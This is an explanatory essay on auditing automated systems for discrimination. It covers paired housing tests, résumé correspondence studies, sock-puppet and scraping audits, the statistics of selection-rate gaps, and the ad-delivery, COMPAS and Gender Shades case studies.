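# Algorithmic auditing from outside: from newspaper investigations to bias bounties, and what such audits can reveal

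## What an algorithmic audit is and how it measures discrimination

An algorithmic audit is a structured test of whether an automated system's behaviour or effects are discriminatory or otherwise harmful. The system might rank job applicants, set prices, choose which advertisements a person sees or estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its provider is the organisation that builds or runs it. Audits typically look for unequal treatment of a protected group, which is defined by a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race or sex. But Vecchione, Barocas and Levy point out in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) that people now use the word "audit" for almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including plain tests of accuracy and checks on the political balance of a news feed.

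The methods of algorithmic auditing come mostly from field experiments that social scientists devised to catch landlords and employers treating people differently by race, although some software audits follow the model of financial audits. A person turned away by a landlord cannot know how the same landlord would have treated someone else, so the experiments provide a second person for comparison.

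### Testers at the landlord's door

Vecchione and colleagues trace the practice to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers worked together to document discrimination. No statute yet protected civil rights, so the groups could rely only on persuasion, and some went through the results with the businesses they had tested. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the practice into a way to measure discrimination. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the term "audit study" to their housing studies. The department ran a national study about once a decade from 1977.

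For the fourth of these, *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. In each test, the researchers picked a recently advertised home at random and sent two trained people to ask about it, one white and the other Black, Hispanic or Asian. The two were the same sex and similar in age, and both presented themselves as plainly able to afford the home. Each tried to make an appointment, asked what was available and asked to see it, then separately recorded what happened. In one test, an agent showed the white tester a two-bedroom and a one-bedroom flat. Two hours later, staff at the same office told the Hispanic tester that nothing was available.

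A single result like that proves little, because someone may have taken the flats in between. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the share of tests that favoured the minority partner from the share that favoured the white partner, and use the difference as a lower-bound estimate of systematic discrimination. Chance differences should favour each side about equally and cancel out. By this measure, outright refusals had become rare, but agents mentioned 11.4 percent fewer available units to Black renters than to equally qualified white renters, and 17.0 percent fewer homes to Black buyers than to equally qualified white buyers. A Black renter who got an appointment and saw a flat would have had no reason to suspect that white renters were told about more units. For Hispanic buyers, the study found no statistically significant difference.

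The test ends with the first enquiry, so it doesn't measure how people are treated when they apply, seek a mortgage or negotiate a lease. The testers also had stronger finances than the average minority home-seeker. For these reasons, Turner and colleagues think their figures probably understate discrimination.

Critics of in-person testing object that two people never differ in race alone. Researchers match testers on height, weight, dialect and dress and train them for days, but differences remain. The testers also know what the study is about and may unintentionally behave in ways that produce the expected result. Testers are expensive, so a hiring study may rest on only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can then swing the result.

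### Résumés that differ only in a name

Correspondence studies avoid most of these problems by sending employers written applications from people who do not exist. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They adapted these from real ones, sorted them into higher and lower quality, and usually sent each employer four, two of each quality. Within each pair, they randomly assigned a distinctively white name (Emily Walsh, Greg Baker) to one résumé and a distinctively Black name (Lakisha Washington, Jamal Jones) to the other. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and dropped any that people in Chicago did not associate with the intended race.

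Random assignment lets researchers conclude that a name caused a difference in callbacks. Each résumé has two possible outcomes, the employer's response if it carries the name Greg and the response if it carries the name Jamal. The effect of the name is the difference between them, but nobody can observe both. If the names are assigned at random, the Greg résumés and the Jamal résumés are alike on average in everything else, including things the researcher never thought to record. The callback rate of each set then estimates what would have happened if every résumé had carried that kind of name, and the difference between the two rates estimates the average effect of the name. Chance could also produce a difference, so researchers use a significance test to calculate how often chance alone would produce one at least as large. Ordinary employment statistics don't allow this comparison, because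 employers see things about applicants that researchers do not.

Employers called back 9.65 percent of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names. The white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks, about the advantage that eight more years of experience would have brought. Black-sounding names got a third fewer callbacks, though Vecchione and colleagues mistakenly describe them as "about 50% less likely" to get one. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black-sounding names, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

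The experimenters randomised names, so strictly the conclusion is about names. An employer might read "Lakisha" as a sign of social class as well as of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this by comparing callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who had given their children that name, and found little relation. The experiment also measured only callbacks, which Vecchione and colleagues describe as a "thin slice" of the hiring process. They cite a review by Quillian and colleagues of more than 100 such studies, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. Those 13 found substantial further discrimination after the callback. The method also deceives employers and takes up their time without their consent. Researchers have generally accepted this ethical drawback because the evidence matters and is hard to get otherwise.

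At most four résumés per advertisement were too few to reveal much about any particular employer. To study individual employers, Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sent 83,643 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. They aimed to cover 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county, with eight applications per job. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a Black name and one with a white name. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names.

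Firms varied widely around that average. The fifth of companies with the widest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues could identify 23 companies as discriminating with high confidence. They withheld the names at first, but Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) later graded 97 of the employers publicly in *A Discrimination Report Card*. In the earlier paper, the gaps varied little between the outside vendors whose systems ran the companies' hiring sites, so Kline and colleagues infer that screening algorithms probably do not explain the differences between firms. A correspondence study measures the whole path from application to phone call, so by itself it cannot separate the effects of people from those of programs.

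### Turning the method on software

Sandvig and colleagues proposed in 2014 that researchers test online platforms for discrimination as they had tested landlords, and set out five designs for doing so. They saw that a housing study estimates how common discrimination is among thousands of landlords, none of whom matters individually, while with search engines there may be only one company worth testing. That makes the audit more like investigative reporting, and the researchers face an opponent with lawyers.

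The most direct method is the code audit, in which the researcher reads the program. US regulators set a precedent in 1984, when they ordered airline reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked, after American Airlines had rigged its SABRE system to list its own flights first. The auditor sees the rule itself, but a modern ranking program contains no explicit instruction to discriminate, and the effects of a formula with many variables are hard to see until someone enters values. When the discussion site Reddit published most of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did, and the people investigating it ended up running data through it. Publishing code also helps spammers, and companies guard theirs as a trade secret.

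A researcher who cannot get the code can survey users about what they saw, or collect their searches and results. Sandvig and colleagues call this a noninvasive user audit. It captures real experience without disturbing the platform. But nothing is randomised, so if poorer users report worse search results, the cause could be the algorithm or differences in how they search. The sample must also contain enough people from each group, memory is unreliable, and people dislike discussing income or health. Software that records the screen removes the memory problem. Robertson and colleagues combined a survey with a browser extension to study partisan bias in Google's results.

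A scraping audit uses a script instead of real users to send a platform many queries and store the answers. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used one to find that Netflix sorted its films into 76,897 micro-genres. Scraping is inexpensive and thoroughly covers what the platform will show to anyone who asks. But a script does not behave like a customer, so it may miss what the platform shows to particular people. The form that Sandvig and colleagues describe also involves no random assignment.

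In a sock puppet audit, the researcher writes programs that pose as users, with invented accounts that differ in a chosen trait, and compares how the platform treats them. This automates the résumé experiment, and it can test for discrimination based on traits that real people would rather not disclose, such as HIV status. Auditors of language models use a similar method when they swap the names in otherwise identical prompts. However, a puppet has only the history the researcher gave it, and enough puppets might disturb the system under study. Providers also often forbid them in their terms of service.

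Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced audit, in which paid or volunteer humans replace the sock puppets. Hannak and colleagues hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check whether shopping sites showed different customers different prices or products. Human testers are less likely to break rules against bots, but they cost more. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) also object in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* that such workers may not resemble a system's actual users and are doing assigned tasks rather than using the system as they normally would.

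In all five designs, auditors also test only for harms that someone has thought of, and more data doesn't remove this limit. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that worked for months on gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software. After release, users found that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

### Who does the audit, and what they can see

That team was conducting an internal audit, which is one carried out by the provider's own staff. Outsiders carry out external audits, which can be commissioned or independent. In a commissioned audit, the provider hires the auditor. In an independent audit, the two have no contract, as when a newspaper, a university group or a campaigning organisation runs the test. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) call internal, commissioned and independent audits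 first-party, second-party and third-party audits. They warn that hired auditors may cater to their clients, resulting in "audit washing".

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that an auditor can be paid by the company it audits and stay independent, given strict safeguards such as legal liability for false assurance and a ban on selling the client other services. They note that companies already pay for their own financial audits. They work for BABL AI, a firm that performs algorithmic audits, so they know the practice firsthand but also have an interest in the answer. They also doubt that a test by outsiders with no access to the system is an audit in the conventional sense, by which they mean a check against published criteria that ends in a pass or a fail. A journalist looking for harm doesn't work from such criteria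 and can find faults that none of them cover.

Audits also differ in how much access the auditor has, whoever pays for them. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model itself, such as its code, its weights (the numbers it learns in training) or its internal activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer). Hartmann and colleagues hold that black-box access is insufficient for outside auditors, and the Reddit episode suggests that code alone is insufficient too. An auditor with both the model and realistic data can run every test that an outsider can, and can then look for the cause of what the tests show. Most independent auditors have had only black-box access.

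### Measuring a gap

Whatever its design, an audit for discrimination usually counts how many people in each of two groups got the favourable outcome. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who got that outcome. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' selection rates. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the United States, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a reason for scrutiny.

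Suppose a screening program passes 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.45, the demographic parity gap is 15 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, which falls below four-fifths. But a program that treated men and women identically would still pass somewhat different numbers of each in any particular batch. The two-proportion z-test compares the observed gap with the gap that luck would typically produce:

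z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the overall selection rate, in this case 105 of 200, or 0.525. The denominator is about 0.071, so z = 0.15 / 0.071, or about 2.1. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because if the groups really had equal chances, luck would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. The program's gap is therefore statistically significant, but only narrowly.

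If the pass rates stay the same but each group has only 40 people, 24 men and 18 women pass. The impact ratio is still 0.75, but the denominator of z grows to 0.112 and z falls to about 1.3. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 18 times in 100. The result therefore doesn't show whether the program is biased or fair, since either kind of program could easily have produced these numbers.

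The same arithmetic applied to the résumé studies shows how far the ratio and the test can part company.

| Comparison | Selection rates | Applications or people per group | Gap, in points | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60% and 45% | 100 | 15 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| The same, smaller groups | 60% and 45% | 40 | 15 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| Bertrand and Mullainathan, all names | 9.65% and 6.45% | 2,435 | 3.2 | 0.67 | 4.1 |
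| Bertrand and Mullainathan, male names only | 8.87% and 5.83% | 575 and 549 | 3.0 | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| Kline and colleagues | 25.1% and 23.0% | about 41,800 | 2.1 | 0.92 | about 7 |

An auditor needs both the impact ratio, which measures how large a disparity is, and the z-test, which measures how sure one can be that it exists. For male names alone, Bertrand and Mullainathan's ratio is far below four-fifths, but the result narrowly misses significance. Kline and colleagues' ratio of 0.92 would pass the four-fifths rule comfortably, but their own test, which allows for several applications going to the same job, gives a z of about 12, which rules out chance. The ratio also depends on how often the system selects people overall. A gap of two or three percentage points produces a low ratio when employers call back fewer than one applicant in ten, but a fairly high one when they call back a quarter.

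In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) criticises auditors who compare a single number with a fixed threshold, because this raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. Small groups are often of most interest, and a sample that looks ample for women or for Black applicants can contain very few Black women over 40. Collecting more data helps slowly, since detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many tests. Checking many companies also increases the risk of false accusations. An auditor who checked 108 companies that did not discriminate, using the usual 5% significance level, would expect to accuse about five of them. Kline and colleagues flagged 23 companies using a stricter method, under which no more than about one should have been flagged by mistake.

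A significant gap is evidence of discrimination only to the extent that the groups were comparable to begin with. In a correspondence study, the random draw makes them comparable. A provider's own records involve no such draw, so if the men who applied had more relevant training than the women, a program that used training as its only criterion would still show a gap. A gap of zero does not rule out discrimination either. On average, the employers in Kline and colleagues' study contacted men and women at almost exactly the same rate, but clothing shops tended to favour women and wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men.

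## Journalists and academics test deployed systems, 2013 to 2017

From 2012, academics and reporters applied these methods to systems already in everyday use. None of them could read the provider's code, so they studied the advertisements a system displayed, the prices it quoted or, in one case, what later happened to the people it had scored.

### Arrest advertisements beside people's names

In 2012, a Google search for "Latanya Sweeney" brought up an advertisement headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?". The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records, but its database held no arrest record under that name. Searches for three women called Jill brought up neutral advertisements from the same company, although its database did hold arrest records under all three names. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) tested whether these examples were part of a pattern.

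She could not invent names, as the résumé studies had, because the advertisements appeared only when someone searched for an exact first and last name on the advertiser's list. She therefore took 63 first names, mostly from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment and a study of California birth records, and collected the full names of 2,184 people on the web with those first names. Photographs confirmed that the first names were a good guide to race. Over a month she searched for each full name once on google.com and once on reuters.com, a news site that carried advertisements supplied by Google. She cleared the browser's memory between searches so that one could not influence the next.

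On Reuters, 60 percent of the Instant Checkmate advertisements beside Black-identifying names contained the word "arrest" (291 of 488), compared with 48 percent of those beside white-identifying names (308 of 638). The difference is far larger than chance would produce (z of about 3.8). If a neutral advertisement counts as the favourable outcome, the impact ratio is just under four-fifths. On Google's own site, 92 percent of the company's advertisements for Black-identifying names suggested an arrest, compared with 80 percent of those for white-identifying names.

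These percentages leave out names that brought up no Instant Checkmate advertisement, so they understate the difference. Of all the names Sweeney searched on Reuters, 35 percent of the Black-identifying ones and 23 percent of the white-identifying ones produced an arrest advertisement. On Google, the counts were 335 and 53, though the sample contained many more white-identifying names. There were exceptions, such as the white-identifying name Dustin, for which 81 percent of the advertisements on Reuters mentioned arrest.

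Sweeney could not say who was responsible. An advertiser could give Google several versions of its text for the same name. Google showed them equally often at first, then favoured whichever version people clicked more. Instant Checkmate might have supplied more arrest texts for Black-identifying names, or it might have supplied the same texts for all names and people clicked the "Arrested?" version more often when the name was Black-identifying. The company's founders told Sweeney that they had assigned texts by groups of last names, without regard to first names. If so, readers' clicks are the more likely explanation, but confirming this would have required Google's click records and the company's submissions, and she had neither. Her design was also weaker than a résumé experiment because she used real people's names, so she could not vary first or last names at random while holding the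 other fixed.

The advertisements were also easy to change, so Sweeney recorded further results on 30 websites before announcing anything. In her acknowledgements she thanks Harvard's lawyers for making publication possible "in the face of legal threats".

### Simulated browsers and a job advertisement

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, restored random assignment by using simulated users. Their program, AdFisher, ran a sock puppet audit of Google's advertising. Google's Ad Settings page let people see and edit parts of the profile the company kept on them, including their gender, so AdFisher could create two sets of browsers that differed only in the gender setting.

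In the best-known experiment, from May 2014, it started 1,000 fresh Firefox browsers in 100 batches of ten. Within each batch, it randomly set half to female and half to male. Every browser then visited the same 100 employment websites, went to the *Times of India* site and recorded the advertisements Google placed there.

Datta and colleagues used 900 of the browsers to train a classifier, a program that predicts a browser's gender setting from its advertisements, rather than deciding in advance which advertisements to compare. On the remaining 100, the classifier was correct 93 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by chance. Testing on separate browsers matters because, among hundreds of different advertisements, some will appear more often in one group by luck.

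To check the 93 percent, they used a permutation test. If the gender setting had no effect, shuffling the labels "male" and "female" would make no difference. AdFisher shuffled the labels within each batch a million times and found that the classifier almost never did as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. Unlike the z-test in the previous section, the permutation test does not assume that observations are independent. That matters here because the browsers were competing for advertisements paid for from the same budgets.

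The advertisements that best identified a male browser came from a career-coaching service offering "$200k+" executive jobs. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male browsers and 318 times to the female ones.

That result came from one advertiser in one month. When Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment in July, the coaching advertisements appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to male browsers, but they were too few to be statistically significant. Two variations in July, and a May version without the job sites, also found no significant difference. A second finding held up in all three repeats. Browsers that had visited websites about substance abuse saw advertisements for a rehabilitation centre 3,309 times, although their Ad Settings page listed no interests. The comparison group never saw one. The browsers had visited the centre's own website, among others, so Datta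 and colleagues suspected that the centre was advertising to past visitors.

Like Sweeney's study, the AdFisher experiment could not identify the cause of the gap it found. The coaching service might have asked to reach men, Google might have chosen to target them, or an algorithm might have found that men clicked more often. AdFisher could show that the gender setting affected the advertisements, but failing to find an effect would not prove that a setting had none. Google might, for example, have treated all the browsers alike because they shared an internet address. The experiment also could not test race directly, because Ad Settings had no entry for it.

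### Comparing prices

In 2012, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the office supplier Staples charged different prices in different places and that the travel site Orbitz showed Mac users more expensive hotels, as a researcher who did follow-up work later recalled in The Conversation. To find out how common this was, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues tested ten large retailers and six travel sites with 300 people hired through Mechanical Turk (*Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, 2014).

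Two shoppers can see different prices for reasons that have nothing to do with who they are. A shop may change a price between one search and the next, or its data centres may be out of sync. To measure this noise, the researchers passed each worker's searches through their own server, which at the same moment sent two more identical searches from blank browsers, which had no history. Any difference between those two sets of results had to be noise. The researchers counted a difference between the worker's results and a blank browser's as personalisation only if it was larger than the difference between the two blank browsers.

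The researchers found personalization on four of the retailers and five of the travel sites. On most sites fewer than one product in 200 had inconsistent prices, but the differences could be large. One worker was shown a price of $633 for a hotel that was listed at $565 in the blank browsers. On the sites with frequent inconsistencies, the workers' prices were higher on average.

Real people differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what triggered the higher price. Hannak and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with invented accounts, changing one feature at a time. Cheaptickets and Orbitz gave lower hotel prices to logged-in members. Home Depot and Travelocity changed results for people on phones. Expedia and Hotels.com placed visitors in groups and showed some groups more expensive hotels first, to see what each group would buy. Expedia confirmed this, according to one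 of the researchers quoted in Science News.

None of these practices singles out a protected group. The experiment did not test whether protected groups were treated differently, because the invented accounts varied only in login status, browser, device and shopping history. Charging customers different prices is generally legal in the United States.

Some pricing rules are simple enough to map completely. *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service* reports the tutoring company's prices for about 33,000 US postcodes. Nearly three-quarters got the lowest price, while about 8 percent, in the Northeast and parts of New York, got the highest price, $3,240. Because the test covered every possible input, the results have no sampling error.

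### How reporters audited a secret risk score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe, the company that sold it, derived the scores from 137 questions that defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. According to ProPublica, a non-profit US newsroom, Northpointe disclosed that the factors included education and employment but kept the calculation secret.

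*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audits in fields such as finance, food labelling and nursing homes, and found that every audit system gave its auditors some access to confidential information. ProPublica's reporters had no such right, and no copy of COMPAS to query. But Florida has strong open-records laws, and Broward County used COMPAS when deciding whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) explains how the reporters reconstructed the program's record from public files.

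ProPublica's reporters asked the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, for two years of COMPAS risk scores and received data on 18,610 people. They kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They used jail and prison records to determine when each person had been locked up. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong.

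Following Northpointe's documents, the reporters defined recidivism, or reoffending, as a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The reporters treated both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies took more interest in them than in low ones.

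They could then compare predictions with outcomes for 7,214 people whose later records they believed were complete enough. The table gives their counts for Black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
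| Reoffended, but had a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a medium or high score and reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black defendants who did to have been labeled low risk. ProPublica also fitted a statistical model that controlled for age, sex, criminal history and later offending, and found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

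Querying COMPAS could not have produced this table. An auditor with black-box access could have entered pairs of invented defendants and seen whether some detail raised the score, as AdFisher did with gender. But nobody can check whether a prediction about an invented defendant was right. Calculating error rates requires real people's scores and a record of what they went on to do, so old scores and court files were more useful for this purpose than the ability to run the program.

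But those files, which Northpointe's defence also depended on, record arrests, not crimes. ProPublica cites Canadian researchers who found racial disparities in another risk score and suggested that bias in the justice system may distort measurements of "true" recidivism. If police in Broward County were quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51 and 39 percent reflects policing.

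### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe rejected the analysis. Its defence was that a given score meant the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, states this standard, which comes from educational and psychological testing, as an equation:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = Black) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = white)

Here S is the score, R is the defendant's race and Y is 1 if the person reoffends. The equation must hold for every score s, so that a judge can read a 7 the same way for any defendant. Chouldechova checked COMPAS against ProPublica's data and found that it came close to meeting this standard. Similarly, the last row of the table shows that 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended.

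The two sides were dividing by different groups of people. Northpointe started with everyone who had a certain score and asked how many reoffended. ProPublica started with everyone who had not reoffended and asked how many had received a high score anyway. Four quantities connect the questions:

- p, the base rate, is the share of a group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a higher-risk label who reoffend.
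- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who had a low-risk label.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders who had a higher-risk label.

Take a group of N people. Of these, pN reoffend, and the program correctly labels (1 − FNR) × pN of them higher risk. These true positives make up a fraction PPV of all the higher-risk labels, so the false positives must number (1 − PPV)/PPV times as many. Dividing the false positives by the number who do not reoffend, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate, and N cancels:

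FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the program correctly labels 325 of them higher-risk. Those 325 are 60 percent of all the higher-risk labels, so the program also wrongly labels about 217 of the 500 people who did not reoffend, a false positive rate of 43 percent. In the second group the base rate is 0.4. The program correctly labels 260 of the 400 reoffenders and wrongly labels about 173 of the other 600 people, a false positive rate of 29 percent. The PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, but the false positive rate is about 1.5 times as high in the first.

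The same thing happened in Broward County. Putting the counts from ProPublica's table into the formula gives the false positive rates its reporters found, 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. Raising the base rate for white defendants to 51 percent, the rate for Black defendants, and changing nothing else raises their false positive rate from 23 to 38 percent, so the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap.

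If two groups have different base rates and the predictions are imperfect, no adjustment to the program can make a score mean the same thing for both groups and also give them equal false positive and false negative rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan independently proved a similar result at about the same time. A provider could set a different cut-off for each race to even out false positive rates, but a higher-risk label would then mean something different for each race.

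The formula explains the gap but doesn't show that it is harmless. Chouldechova considers a court that jails everyone with a higher-risk label and releases everyone else. Among people who would not have reoffended, it would jail Black defendants about twice as often as white ones, even though the score met Northpointe's standard. The difference persisted among people with short criminal records who were charged only with misdemeanours. In other settings, a higher-risk label brings extra help, so the same error would benefit the person labelled. Which measure matters therefore depends on how officials use the score. Chouldechova does not conclude that courts should abandon such tools, because a large body of research finds them more accurate than professional judgement.

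COMPAS did less well by Northpointe's standard when ProPublica compared women with men. Among people rated high risk, 47.5 percent of women and 61.2 percent of men reoffended within two years, so a high score exaggerated a woman's risk relative to a man's. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Errors in the data and the model

ProPublica published its data, and researchers used them in many later studies of fairness. Three years later, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in how the reporters had built the two-year files. Their court records stopped on 1 April 2016, so they could not follow anyone scored after 1 April 2014 for a full two years. The reporters correctly removed the people in this group who had not reoffended, but kept those who had. The error raised the calculated two-year reoffending rate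 from about 36 percent to 45 percent.

The extra reoffenders also distorted the positive predictive values, which depend on how common reoffending is, but they barely affected ProPublica's main finding. The false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate only from those who did, so including too many reoffenders need not change either rate much. Barenstein found that both stayed about the same after the correction. The fairness measures also still conflict, since that requires only that the base rates differ.

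The claim that comparable Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score is less secure, because it depends on whether the statistical model properly accounted for everything else that affects the score. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* describes an attempt to reconstruct parts of the COMPAS formula from public data, which contradicted some of ProPublica's inferences about the formula. The score appeared to vary nonlinearly with age, and once the researchers accounted for that, it did not necessarily depend on race. This does not affect the table of errors, which compares scores with outcomes and assumes nothing about the formula. The researchers also found signs that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed. Such mistakes could lengthen a person's time in prison without showing up in any comparison of racial averages.

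## Named companies, repeat tests and controlled experiments, 2018 to 2022

Sweeney and the AdFisher researchers found unequal treatment in Google's advertising, but they could not tell whether Google or its advertisers had caused it. They also could not show whether publishing such a result made a provider change anything. From 2018, auditors made progress on both problems. Two researchers tested the products of three named companies, and a follow-up study tested the same products a year later. Other teams bought Facebook advertisements themselves, so they controlled every choice an advertiser makes and could trace any remaining unequal treatment to the platform.

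### Testing face software on members of parliament

Gender classification software labels the face in a photograph male or female. In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii, all sold it to developers, who sent in a picture over the internet and got back a label. None of the three described its training photographs or gave accuracy figures for existing test sets. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested all three with the same black-box access that any customer had.

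Existing collections of test photographs contained few darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government set designed to be geographically diverse, 79.6 percent of the people were lighter-skinned and only 4.4 percent were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. All six countries ranked high for the share of women in parliament, and their governments post members' photographs under permissive licences.

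They sorted the faces by skin type because racial categories differ between countries and skin can vary widely within one category. Three people labelled each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, six skin types that dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk, and a dermatologist made the final decision. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker, so mistaking a type II for a type III did not change a face's group. The labellers judged sex from names, titles and appearance, and used two categories because the software did. The set was 21 percent darker women, 25 percent darker men, 23 percent lighter women and 30 percent lighter men.

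The table gives the share of each group's faces that the software labelled with the wrong sex in April and May 2017. (The paper defines these figures as one minus the positive predictive value, but they add up correctly only as the share of each group that got the wrong label.)

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
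| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A customer who saw only the last column would think that Microsoft's product worked about 94 percent of the time for everyone. Darker women made up about a fifth of the set but accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the errors, depending on the company. On a set with IJB-A's mix of people, a program with Microsoft's error rates would score about 98 percent, because the set would contain few of the people it most often misclassifies.

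Dividing the faces by skin type alone, or by sex alone, also hides part of the pattern. Face++ mislabelled almost no darker men and about 6 percent of lighter women, but more than a third of darker women. Chance does not explain gaps this large. IBM's software mislabelled about 94 of 271 darker women and one of 385 lighter men, which gives a z-score of about 12.

Differences in photo quality might have caused the errors, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, where 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned members had portraits of similar quality. Microsoft's software mislabelled 23.8 percent of the darker women there and nobody else. IBM's software mislabelled 33.1 percent of the darker women, and Face++ mislabelled 36.0 percent. Only about 27 of the South Africans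 were lighter women, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence that a program is accurate for that group. A program that mislabelled one lighter woman in ten would still have about a 6 percent chance of getting all 27 right. But there were about 154 darker women, enough to show that differences between countries' photographs were not the main cause of the errors.

The test could not identify that cause. Darker skin may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training photographs, which the companies had not disclosed. Official portraits are also easy to classify because they are well lit and mostly face the camera, so Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday pictures.

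### Did publicity cause the repairs?

On 19 December 2017, the researchers sent IBM, Microsoft and Face++ a version of the paper that did not name them. The *New York Times* reported the findings with the companies' names on 9 February 2018, and the researchers presented them at a conference two weeks later. They borrowed this sequence from coordinated disclosure, in which a security researcher first reports a flaw privately, then publishes it on an agreed schedule. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after receiving the paper, just before the conference. Microsoft released one after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

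In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the test again with the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and a small firm called Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
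| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |

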